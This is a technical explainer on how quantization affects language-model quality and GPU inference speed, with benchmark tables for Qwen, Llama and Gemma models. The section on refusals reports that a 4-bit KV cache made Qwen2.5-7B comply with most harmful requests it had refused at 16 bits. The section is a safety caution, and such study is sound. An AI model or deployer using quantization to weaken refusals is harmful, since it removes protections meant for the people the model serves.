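Perplexity takes little compute to measure and hardly varies between runs. But at each position it uses only the probability of the token that actually comes next, and gains at some positions can offset losses at others. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the quantized model gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. If the text continues with the second token, the quantized model scores better, even though rounding has shifted its probabilities away from the original's.

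Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' complete predictions:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the quantized model's. In the example, this gives 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.4) = 0.023, and the third token adds nothing. The divergence is never negative, so changes at different positions can't cancel out. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) reports it for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It was small for all three at 4 bits and large at 2 bits. At 3 bits it was clearly larger than at 4, but it was smaller for the larger models. The divergence shows only how far the predictions have moved, not whether the answers are worse.

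Accuracy on a test is closer to what users care about, but it is an imprecise measure. If a model gets 70% of 100 questions right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 points, which is more than most 4-bit models lose. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is often used to test reasoning models, has only 30 questions a year, so each question changes the score by 3.3 points.

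### Answers that flip

Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. Dutta and colleagues called these changes "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on picking the better of two answers. Plain rounding to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions, but accuracy rose by only 0.07 points because 94 decisions went from right to wrong and 96 from wrong to right. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, 37.6% of decisions changed.

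Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right roughly balance, even though most answers start out right and a wrong answer can change to another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain that a model usually gives one option a much higher probability when it is right, and gives several options similar probabilities when it is wrong. Rounding therefore changes a larger share of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and rounding changes 3% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. Then 21 right answers become wrong and 45 wrong answers change. With four options per question, a third of those 45 would become right by chance, and the real share is usually a bit higher. If it is 40%, 18 become right. Rounding has then changed 66 answers, but accuracy has fallen by only 0.3 points.

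*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) also found that flips were concentrated on questions where the original model gave no answer a high probability. For one of the two models tested, the original version gave its top answer a probability below 70% on 16% of the questions. Those questions accounted for all of the flips with Q8_0, 90% with Q4_K_M and 86% with NVFP4. For the other model, which has 27 billion parameters, the original version gave its top answer a probability of at least 90% on 19,233 questions. The 8-bit versions changed none of those answers, Q4_K_M changed 4 and NVFP4 changed 28. Restarting the software or changing the batch size also flips some answers, so not every difference between two runs comes from quantization.

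Someone who uses a model to draft emails will probably never notice flips. Flips matter more when the model is used to sort thousands of documents, because a 4-bit version may put several percent of them in a different category than the original model would.

### The evidence that 4 bits is nearly lossless

The best-known defense of 4-bit models comes from Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*. They ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The FP8 and INT8 versions have 8-bit weights and activations, while the INT4 version has 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. These are the scores for the 8B model:

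| Test | BF16 | FP8 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven older academic tests | 74.1 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| Six harder academic tests | 27.6 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| Chat (Arena-Hard) | 25.8 | 26.8 | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| Code with stricter checks (HumanEval+) | 60.7 | 61.3 | 60.0 | 59.1 |
| Long texts (RULER) | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 81.1 |

The 8-bit versions score above the original as often as below it, as one would expect from chance. The 4-bit version scores below the original in every row, but most of the losses are under two points. The larger models lost proportionally less. Kurtić and colleagues also compared the text the models wrote. Quantized 8B models mostly made the same points as the original in different words. Their answers shared about 62% of their words with the original's, by one measure of overlap, but scored 0.95 out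 of 1 on a measure of similarity in meaning.

These results depend on careful quantization. The team used GPTQ with well-chosen calibration text and clipped the largest weights. Its 4-bit 8B model averaged 52.3 on chat and code, compared with 53.7 for the original and 49.4 for an AWQ version. Plain rounding can lose much more quality, even in large models. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) reports a substantial drop when Qwen3-32B was rounded to 4 bits, even though each scale covered only 128 weights.

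*GAMMA* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-32B averaging 3 bits scored 85.97 on a set of short tests, slightly above the original's 84.83. The method gives more bits to the sensitive parts of a model and fewer to the rest. The tests include PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations and requires no long chain of steps. Models at 3 bits lose much more quality on reasoning tests.

### Reasoning

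A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens of working before it answers, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen models that had learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The table gives their average scores on five tests of mathematics, science and code, using the best quantization method tested in each case. The 8-bit versions have 8-bit weights, activations and KV cache, while the versions in the other two columns have only their weights quantized.

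| Parameters | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 38.1 |
| 7 billion | 63.3 | 64.2 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 | 72.9 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 32 billion | 74.5 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 71.3 |

Picking the best of several methods after the test slightly inflates the quantized models' scores, which probably explains why every 8-bit model scores above the original. The 4-bit models score within two points of the original at every size. At 3 bits, the smallest model loses more than ten points and the largest loses about three.

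Quantization lowers accuracy more on harder problems. When Liu and colleagues quantized the weights, activations and cache of the 32B model to 4 bits, it lost 4.2 points on AIME, 1.4 on a mixed set of mathematics problems and nothing on primary-school problems. The loss also depends on how the model was trained. At 3 bits, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), lost 15 points on AIME, while the model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 lost 10.

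Kurtić and colleagues tested the same family and averaged scores over 20 answers to each question, which makes their figures steadier. At 4 bits, the 1.5B model kept 93.5% of its score, the 7B model 98.3%, and the 32B model 99.5%.

The Qwen3 models show how much the method matters. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, averaged six reasoning tests, with at most 100 questions each, so differences of a point or two mean little:

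| Method | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | Qwen3-4B, 3-bit | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4-bit | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 original | 72.5 | 72.5 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Plain rounding | 61.2 | – | 75.6 | – |
| GPTQ | 71.6 | 67.1 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| AWQ | 73.2 | 45.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |

The 3-bit AWQ version of the 4B model lost 27 points here but only 3 on general tests such as PIQA. Someone who saw only the general tests would have thought the model was fine.

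The calibration text also makes a large difference. When Lian and colleagues quantized the 4B model to 3 bits with GPTQ, its average accuracy was 28% if they calibrated on Wikipedia text and 65% if they calibrated on the original model's mathematical reasoning. All the figures in the table come from files calibrated the second way, so an ordinary 3-bit download could do considerably worse.

Quantized models may also write more before they answer. Lian and colleagues found that 4-bit GPTQ lengthened the reasoning of the 4B model by an average of 12% and that of the 30B model by 4%. At 3 bits the increases were 49% and 19%, and AWQ nearly quadrupled the length for the 4B model. Liu and colleagues, who tested older models, found no lengthening at 4 bits, only at 3 bits. In both studies, the effect was small at 4 bits and serious below that. According to *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They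 Need to Think Longer* (2026), the models often reach the right answer partway through but don't settle on it. Lowering the probability of 50 words that express hesitation shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23%.

### Long texts, other languages and tools

Kurtić and colleagues found that 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.7 points on RULER, which tests models on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. *AlignQuant* (2026) reports a larger loss for a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, whose score on questions about texts of about 64,000 tokens fell from 48.8 to 41.7 when quantized with AWQ. A method that keeps sensitive regions at higher precision scored 48.1, and its lead over AWQ was nearly three times as large as on shorter texts.

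Quantizing the cache adds another risk for long texts. In *D-Quant* (2026), most low-bit cache methods worked reasonably well on short texts but got rapidly worse as the texts grew. D-Quant's own method, at 2.26 bits, kept Qwen3-8B within a point of its 16-bit average. But even with a 16-bit cache, the model's score fell from 94.7 at 4,000 tokens to 72.1 at 128,000, so length itself is a bigger reason than quantization to distrust a small model with a very long text.

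Most calibration text and most tests are in English, and quantized models tend to lose more quality in other languages. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, rounded models with fewer than 4 billion parameters to 3 bits with GPTQ. Their perplexity worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Results at 4 bits are less consistent. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) tested NF4 versions of two small models on multiple-choice questions. Gemma 4 E4B lost about as much in Hindi (3.9%) as in English (4.3%). Qwen3.5-4B fell to 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba, below the 10% expected from guessing. It had probably stopped answering in the required form, which is a different failure from forgetting facts.

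Mixed-language calibration helps a little. In *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), it lowered perplexity to 14.64, from 14.88 with English alone. Users who work in a language other than English should test the quantized model in that language or choose 8 bits.

The gap between final scores and actual behavior is widest when models work as agents, calling tools such as a search function or a database over many steps. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) ran 456 simulated customer-support cases with a model in BF16 and in a 4-bit AWQ version. Both versions solved about the same number of cases, but the share of calls to nonexistent tools rose from 19.5% in BF16 to 38.3% in AWQ. The test allows up to ten errors per case, so the agent could usually recover. With only two errors allowed, the gap in success between the versions was 13 times wider. The damage varied by model, and some other models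 were unaffected. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also warns that a coding agent's final score can hide changes in how it works.

Other agent tests show smaller effects at 4 bits. In Lian and colleagues' test of multi-step tool use, Qwen3-4B scored 52.1% in BF16, 50.9% at 4 bits and 31.4% at 3 bits. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 55.9%, 54.1% and 47.3% at the same precisions. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) found that neither 8-bit nor 4-bit models were consistently better at recovering when a tool failed. With one prompt, the 8-bit model's completion rate was 28 points higher, but only because it did better on tasks where nothing went wrong. The test had only 20 tasks.

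*Mix-Quant* (2026) reports that rounding does more harm while a model generates text than while it processes a fixed prompt, so quantization is especially risky for long agent runs.

### Where each bit width stands

Quantizing to **8 bits** is safe for models of every size from 1.5 billion parameters up. The quality loss is usually too small to measure, and *Towards Green AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for several 8-bit methods.

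Models with 7 billion parameters or more lose about 0 to 2 points on most tests when quantized to 4 bits, provided the file is well made. Smaller models can lose 3 points or more on reasoning, and losses in languages other than English are less predictable. Calling a 4-bit 32B model "lossless" is fair for its average score but not for its individual answers, and the word overstates how well a 1.5B model keeps its quality.

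The choice of file matters most at **3 bits**. With the best methods, models of around 30 billion parameters lose 0 to 3 points on reasoning, those of 7 to 14 billion lose about 3 to 5, and those under 4 billion lose 5 to 11. With an unsuitable method, the loss can be several times larger. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that methods, tasks and model sizes differ most at 3 bits and recommends testing at that level.

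Quantizing to **2 bits** damages nearly everything. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), three small models were tested on tool use with Polish instructions. All three collapsed between 3 and 2 bits, though each failed differently. Larger models are only partly protected. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the output limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the results of the 16-bit version of Qwen3-32B but not the 2-bit version.

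### A larger model at fewer bits, or a smaller one at more?

A buyer with a fixed amount of memory can run a larger model at fewer bits per weight or a smaller one at more bits. For example, a model with 30 billion parameters at 8 bits takes about as much memory as one with 60 billion at 4 bits. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, compared such pairs in more than 35,000 experiments, using models from 19 million to 176 billion parameters and 3 to 8 bits per weight. They found that 4 bits almost always gave the best quality for a given amount of memory. Going from 8 bits to 4 lowered quality less than doubling the parameters raised it, but at 3 bits the loss outweighed the gain from the extra parameters.

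Those models are very old and were trained on far less text than today's. Ayadi and colleagues repeated the comparison with six quantization methods on Llama 3 and extended it to Qwen3. For a given amount of memory, accuracy improved from 16 bits down to 4 and got worse at 3 and 2, as in 2022. They found exceptions at 3 bits, where one method kept Llama 3 70B about as accurate as its 4-bit version, and medium and large Qwen3 models also did well.

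Liu and colleagues found that a 32B model at 3 bits scored about 17 points higher on a coding test than a 7B model in BF16, though both take about 14.5 GB. The 14B model at 8 bits, which would take about 16 GB, is a fairer comparison, because few people with limited memory would run a 7B model in BF16. The 14B model at 8 bits averaged 72.9 in the table above, and the 32B model at 3 bits averaged 71.3, so the extra parameters gave no advantage. At 4 bits, the 32B model takes about 19 GB and scored 73.7, higher than the 14B model in BF16, which takes 30 GB.

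Below 4 bits, the smaller model can even outperform the larger one. *ThinkBit* (2026) compares several Qwen3 files of 2.5 to 4.5 GB. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and the other columns are mathematics tests of increasing difficulty.

| Model and format | Size | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, Q4_K_M | 2.50 GB | 68.3 | 84.8 | 96.3 | 73.3 | 50.0 |
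| 8B, Q3_K_M | 4.12 GB | 71.0 | 86.5 | 95.8 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| 14B, ThinkBit's 2-bit method | 3.74 GB | 69.5 | 87.7 | 92.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| 14B, 2-bit GGUF | 4.47 GB | 65.2 | 71.2 | 85.2 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 14B, BF16 | 29.5 GB | 77.1 | 88.2 | 97.5 | 76.7 | 60.0 |

The 4B model beats the ordinary 2-bit 14B file on every test while using little more than half the memory. On AIME 2024, it solved 22 of the 30 problems and the 2-bit file solved 4. ThinkBit's method recovers much of the lost quality, but the 14B model still trails the 4B on hard mathematics. The 8B model scores higher than the 4B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It is less of an exception than its 3-bit label suggests, because Q3_K_M averages about 4 bits per weight.

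The comparison should count memory for the cache as well as the weights, as *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) argues. For the same length of text, Qwen3 4B needs as much cache as the 8B, and the 14B needs only 11% more. A smaller Qwen3 model therefore saves memory on weights but hardly any on the cache.

The best starting point is still the largest model that fits at about 4 bits. The owner of a 16 GB card has a harder choice, between Gemma 4 12B at 8 bits and a model twice the size at 3 bits. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the two would perform about equally well. The 12B model is the safer choice for long reasoning or tool use, where 3-bit models do worst. For short questions, both are worth trying.

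### Does more training make a model harder to quantize?

Makers now train small models on far more text than they once did. Around 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given training budget, but Llama 3 8B saw about 2,000 per parameter and Qwen3-8B about 4,400. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, argue that this makes later rounding more harmful. They trained 465 small models, most with 30 to 220 million parameters, and fitted this formula to the damage:

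added loss = C × (Dᵃ ÷ Nᵇ) × e^(−P ÷ γ)

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters and P is the number of bits after rounding. C, a, b and γ are constants that Kumar and colleagues fitted to their results. With their values (a = 0.51, b = 0.34 and γ = 0.59), doubling the training text multiplies the increase in loss from rounding by 1.42, and doubling the parameters divides it by 1.27. Removing one bit multiplies it by 5.4, as much as training on 28 times as much text. They warn that the exact constants won't carry over to other models.

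Training also lowers the loss before rounding, but by less and less. Past some point, according to the formula, extra training increases the damage from rounding by more than it lowers the original loss, so the quantized model gets worse. The intuition is that a heavily trained model packs more information into each weight, so rounding does more damage. Kumar and colleagues saw the same trend with GPTQ, AWQ and plain rounding.

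In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that the learning rate, rather than the amount of training data, drives the damage from rounding. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers lower it toward the end of training. Across the many published snapshots of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens, the damage stayed roughly constant for most of the run, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. In their own experiments, models with 160 million parameters ended up with about the same damage whether they had trained on 10 or 100 billion tokens.

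They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with two learning-rate schedules. With the original schedule, the damage again grew with the amount of text. With a schedule that held the rate constant for longer, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one. Kumar and colleagues had also tried a second schedule and still found growth, but only in their smallest model.

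The later study has better evidence for real models, since it covers training runs of up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The amount of training text may still matter somewhat, given the 70-million-parameter result. The dispute matters little to a buyer, because every finished model has been through the final drop in learning rate. The number of training tokens is a poor guide to how much quality a model will lose to rounding, and Qwen3 models still lose very little at 4 bits despite their enormous training sets.

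Kumar and colleagues have a separate formula for models trained with the rounding in place. It treats low precision as a loss of parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P ÷ γ))

Each extra bit of precision improves quality less than the one before. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fitted a similar curve to models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters, which is some evidence that the pattern holds at sizes hobbyists use.

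### Refusals and other trained behavior

Quantization can weaken the training that makes models refuse some requests. The clearest evidence comes from *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), in which a 4-bit KV cache made Qwen2.5-7B comply with 91% to 100% of the harmful requests it had refused with a 16-bit cache. Mistral-7B complied with at most about 15%. The study attributes the difference to Qwen2.5-7B handling refusals mostly in its first layer, while Mistral-7B handles them across twelve layers.

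That collapse may be part of a more general breakdown. When Liu and colleagues tried one 4-bit cache method on a 7B reasoning model from the same family, the model's average score fell from 63.3 to 6.3. They traced the failure to very large constants that the model adds to its keys and values. A method that rounds before adding these constants scored 61.6. Qwen3 no longer uses such constants, so the result is weak evidence about newer Qwen models.

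Evidence about 4-bit weights is more reassuring, but it concerns behavior other than refusals. Ayadi and colleagues added typos, slang and emoji to trivia questions and found that five 4-bit versions of Llama 3 8B handled the altered questions about as well as the original model. Anyone who relies on a model's refusals, for instance in a service open to the public, should test them with the exact model file and cache setting they will use.

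## How fast does one card generate text?

For one user, a card can generate tokens no faster than its memory bandwidth divided by the bytes it reads per token. For Qwen3-8B in BF16 on an RTX 5090, that limit is 109 tokens per second. Most of the bytes the card reads are weights, so quantization raises the limit as well as saving memory. At 4.5 bits per weight, the limit is about 390 tokens per second.

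The table gives the same ceiling for other cards, in tokens per second, with little text in the cache. A dash means the model doesn't fit.

| Card | Bandwidth | BF16 | 8.5 bits | 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | 109 | 206 | 389 |
| RTX 3090 | 936 GB/s | 57 | 107 | 203 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 896 GB/s | – | 103 | 194 |
| Arc Pro B70 | 608 GB/s | 37 | 70 | 132 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | 448 GB/s | – | 51 | 97 |
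| RTX 4060 Ti 16GB | 288 GB/s | – | 33 | 62 |

Qwen3.8-27B at 4.9 bits per weight takes 16.5 GB, so on a card that can hold it, the upper limit on generation speed is almost the same as for Qwen3-8B in BF16.

Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in fewer than six tokens per second, so all of these cards can generate text faster than that person reads. Speed matters more with reasoning models. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers needs more than three minutes at 50 tokens per second and 50 seconds at 200.

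### How close cards come to the ceiling

Cards with slow memory come very close. Puget Systems, a company that builds workstations, ran Qwen3-8B in 16 bits on an Arc Pro B70 in June 2026 and measured 34.7 tokens per second, 94% of the ceiling. (The share is 87% if one leaves out the lookup table, which the card barely reads.)

Puget Systems had also published 66.9 tokens per second for another 8-billion-parameter model on the same card. Reading the model's 16 GB for each token at that speed would take 1,074 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and the B70 has 608. After readers questioned a similar figure for an AMD card, the company found that its benchmark program had counted tokens with the wrong vocabulary, and it corrected the B70's speed to 35.4 tokens per second. Readers can check a published single-user speed by multiplying it by the size of the model file and comparing the result with the card's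 memory bandwidth. This check doesn't work for mixture-of-experts models or with speculative decoding, a method described below.

| Card | Model | Text in the cache | Ceiling | Measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc Pro B70 | Qwen3-8B, 16-bit | short | 37 | 34.7 | 94% |
| RTX 4060 Ti | Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | short | 62 | 57.5 | 93% |
| RTX 3090 | Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | short | 200 | 100.3 | 50% |
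| RTX 5090 | Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | short | 383 | 213.5 | 56% |
| RTX 5060 Ti | Qwen3-8B, 4-bit | 16,000 tokens | 60 | 51.4 | 85% |
| RTX 5070 Ti | Qwen3-8B, 4-bit | 16,000 tokens | 120 | 87.5 | 73% |
| RTX 3090 | Qwen3-8B, 4-bit | 16,000 tokens | 126 | 87.5 | 70% |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3-8B, 4-bit | 16,000 tokens | 241 | 145.3 | 60% |

*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) reports the RTX 4060 Ti result, and *Benchmarking Nvidia RTX 5090* (nikolasent, 2025) reports the other two Qwen2.5-7B results. Both used Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp. The rows with 16,000 tokens come from the benchmark site Hardware Corner, and their ceilings count 2.4 GB of cache along with 5 GB of weights. The 3090's low 50% dates from February 2025, so older software may partly explain it.

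Part of the gap exists because no program fully reaches the rated bandwidth. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) measured 801 GB/s when an RTX 5080 was only copying data, 83% of its rated 960 GB/s.

Delays between the many small programs in each step also slow generation, and better software can reduce them. *Optimizing Token Generation in llama.cpp's CUDA Backend*, by the llama.cpp developer am17an, describes merging neighboring programs so that the card launches fewer of them and moves less data in between. Together with running some programs at the same time, this raised the speed of gpt-oss-20b on an RTX 5090 from 329 to 419 tokens per second. The developer roughly estimates the ceiling at 520.

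Quantization also leaves some of the work unchanged. *Any-Rate* (2026) timed Llama 3.1 8B on an RTX 5070 Ti. The main weight tables took 5.4 milliseconds per token at 4 bits and 3.1 at 2 bits. Everything else, including attention and a 16-bit table for the final scores, took about 4 milliseconds at either precision. Halving the bits therefore raised the speed by only a third, from about 106 to 141 tokens per second.

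Some software delivers little of the speedup that 4-bit weights make possible. Chen ran Qwen2.5-7B on the L4, a data-center card of the same generation as the RTX 40 series, and measured 62.3 milliseconds per token in BF16. Three versions with about 4 bits per weight took 59.4 milliseconds (NF4), 45.2 (AWQ) and 17.4 (GPTQ running in ExLlamaV2). The GPTQ version was 3.6 times as fast as BF16. An owner who gains little speed from a 4-bit file may get more from the same card by trying another engine.

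### What long texts cost

With 131,072 tokens of text, Qwen3-8B's KV cache is nearly four times the size of its 4-bit weights. Hardware Corner's results show how much reading it slows decode:

| Card and model, 4-bit | 16K | 32K | 65K | 131K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, Qwen3-8B | 145 | 112 | 80 | 49 |
| RTX 3090, Qwen3-8B | 87 | 68 | 47 | 28 |
| RTX 5090, gpt-oss-20b | 249 | 215 | 169 | 112 |
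| RTX 3090, gpt-oss-20b | 129 | 113 | 90 | 62 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b slows down less because half of its layers look back only a short distance, which keeps its cache small.

Long prompts also delay the first token. At the prefill speeds Hardware Corner measured for Qwen3-8B, a 16,384-token prompt takes 2.4 seconds to process on an RTX 5090, 4.5 on a 5070 Ti, 6.4 on a 3090 and 11.3 on a 5060 Ti. The 3090 and the 5070 Ti generate text equally fast, but the 5070 Ti processes prompts about 40% faster.

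### Serving several users from one card

Knoop and Holtmann tested what a small company could do with an RTX 5060 Ti 16GB, an RTX 5070 Ti or an RTX 5090. They rented the cards and served four models with vLLM in 79 configurations, some of them with two cards. The tests covered three kinds of work:

- Questions about long documents, with prompts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, answers of up to 512 tokens and 4 to 16 requests at once.
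- Requests of about 2,000 tokens that switch at random among three LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that fit a model to a task.
- Short chats, with about 256 tokens in and 256 out and 32 to 256 requests at once.

These are the single-card results for Qwen3-8B in NVFP4. Each cell gives the total speed for all requests, in tokens per second, and the average wait for the first token.

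| Work | RTX 5060 Ti | RTX 5070 Ti | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K prompts, 8 requests | 115, 9.7 s | 211, 5.2 s | 411, 0.45 s |
| 16K prompts, 4 requests (8 on the 5090) | 52, 12.4 s | 97, 6.5 s | 232, 1.2 s |
| 32K prompts, 4 requests | – | 34, 46 s | 94, 3.7 s |
| LoRA adapters, 16 requests | 366, 0.42 s | 661, 0.23 s | 889, 0.12 s |
| LoRA adapters, 64 requests | 411, 37 s | 1,044, 11.6 s | 1,683, 0.41 s |
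| Short chats, 64 requests | 1,798, 0.35 s | 2,899, 0.24 s | 4,678, 0.13 s |
| Short chats, 128 requests | 2,114, 0.62 s | 3,554, 0.36 s | 6,894, 0.18 s |

With 8K prompts, the RTX 5090 generated text 3.6 times as fast as the 5060 Ti but delivered the first token 21 times sooner. The likely reason is that eight such requests need about 10 GB of cache, which doesn't fit beside the weights and working space on a 16 GB card, so some requests have to wait. The adapter test shows the same limit. Going from 32 to 64 requests raised the 5060 Ti's total throughput only from 409 to 411 tokens per second, while the wait grew from 10 to 37 seconds. For short chats, even the cheapest card responded in well under a second.

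Knoop and Holtmann found that the 5060 Ti gave the most speed per dollar for short chats. They used prices of $500 for the 5060 Ti, $900 for the 5070 Ti and $2,000 for the RTX 5090. At the late-2026 prices given earlier, the 5070 Ti leads with about 2,900 tokens per second per $1,000, compared with about 2,500 for the 5060 Ti and about 1,100 for the RTX 5090.

Larger models were much slower. Gemma 3 27B in W4A16 reached 112 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 with 8K prompts and four requests, and the first token took 6.8 seconds. Gemma 3 12B in NVFP4 reached 346 tokens per second with eight requests, but neither 16 GB card could handle the 12B model with 8K prompts.

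### Why smaller weights help less in a batch

Knoop and Holtmann also compared formats for Qwen3-8B on the RTX 5090, with 8K prompts and eight requests:

| Format | Total speed | Speed per request | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 260 | 33 | 1.54 s |
| W4A16 | 314 | 39 | 1.03 s |
| NVFP4 | 411 | 51 | 0.45 s |

W4A16 was only 1.21 times as fast as BF16, although its 4-bit weights take up less than a third of the memory. One reason is that the card also has to read the cache at each step, and smaller weights don't shrink it. In BF16, the card reads 16.4 GB of weights and about 10 GB of cache per step. W4A16 cuts only the weights, to about 4.6 GB, so the total falls from about 26.4 GB to 14.6 GB.

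The other reason is prefill, which is limited by arithmetic speed. Reading eight prompts of 8,192 tokens takes at least 5.1 seconds at the card's rated BF16 speed. Writing eight answers of 512 tokens takes 7.5 seconds with BF16 weights or 4.2 seconds with 4-bit weights. The total falls from 12.6 to 9.3 seconds, a speedup of about 1.35 times, which is not far above the measured 1.21. NVFP4 gained more because it also does the arithmetic in 4 bits, which speeds up prefill.

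Prompt length also explains why Puget Systems got 255 tokens per second from Qwen3-8B with eight users on a B70, almost the same as Knoop and Holtmann's BF16 result on a card with three times the bandwidth. The prompts on the B70 had only 500 tokens, so the card had little to read and store for each user, and going from one user to eight raised the time per token only from 29 to 31 milliseconds.

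In very large batches, weight-only quantization stops speeding up generation even when prompts are short. An RTX 5090 needs 9.2 milliseconds to read Qwen3-8B's weights in BF16 and 2.6 at 4.5 bits. The arithmetic takes 0.08 milliseconds per request at either precision, because the card expands the quantized weights to 16 bits first. Up to about 32 requests, reading even the 4.5-bit weights takes longer than the arithmetic, and quantization can make each step up to 3.6 times faster. With 64 requests, the arithmetic takes 5 milliseconds and the possible speedup falls to 1.8 times, and by about 117 requests there is no speedup.

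Weaker cards reach this point at smaller batch sizes. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) found that a laptop RTX 3070 Ti is no longer limited by memory bandwidth at about 43 operations per byte. At 4.5 bits per weight, that is a batch of only 12.

### What the faster formats cost in accuracy

Knoop and Holtmann tested the models on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and everyday situations (HellaSwag). The scores are percentages.

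| Model and format | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, BF16 | 77.3 | 89.0 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, NVFP4 | 75.1 | 87.1 | 72.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B, BF16 | 62.0 | 82.5 | 40.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, W4A16 | 59.0 | 82.0 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, NVFP4 | 58.0 | 78.9 | 38.0 |

With NVFP4, Qwen3-8B lost about 2 points on each of the three tests, and Gemma 3 12B lost about 4 on two of them and 2 on the third. NVFP4 was the fastest format but the least accurate for Gemma, which scored higher with W4A16 on all three tests, especially in mathematics. Knoop and Holtmann say they used 500 MMLU questions, but their stated error of 0.4 points is about what the full test of 14,000 would give. With 500 questions, a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

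For one person with an RTX 50 card, W4A16 is usually the better choice. A single user gains little from NVFP4's faster arithmetic except on long prompts. NVFP4 makes more sense for a busy server or for work with long documents.

### How much faster are mixture-of-experts models?

At about 4.9 bits per weight, Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up 18.6 GB, but the card reads only the 3 billion active weights, or 1.8 GB, for each token. This puts the ceiling on an RTX 5090 at about 980 tokens per second. With the improvements described above, am17an raised the speed from 247 to 352 tokens per second. That is 36% of the ceiling, because the card reads the weights so quickly that fixed delays take up most of the time per token.

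Hardware Corner compared it with ordinary ("dense") Qwen3 models at 4 bits and 16,000 tokens of context:

| Card | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 145 | 142 | 51 |
| RTX 3090 | 87 | 114 | 30 |

The mixture-of-experts model ran only 2.8 to 3.8 times as fast as the dense model of similar size, though it uses less than a tenth as many weights per token. At this length, its cache is almost as large as its active weights, which reduces its advantage.

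Quantizing a mixture-of-experts model more heavily saves memory but hardly any time. Arcee AI's *llama.cpp Benchmarks* include Trinity Mini, a model of this type with about 3 billion active parameters. On an RTX 3090, it generated 157 tokens per second with 6-bit weights and about 180 with either 4-bit or 2-bit weights.

The advantage also shrinks in a batch. If each request picked 8 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 128 experts at random, a batch of B requests would use this share of them:

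share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 8/128)ᴮ

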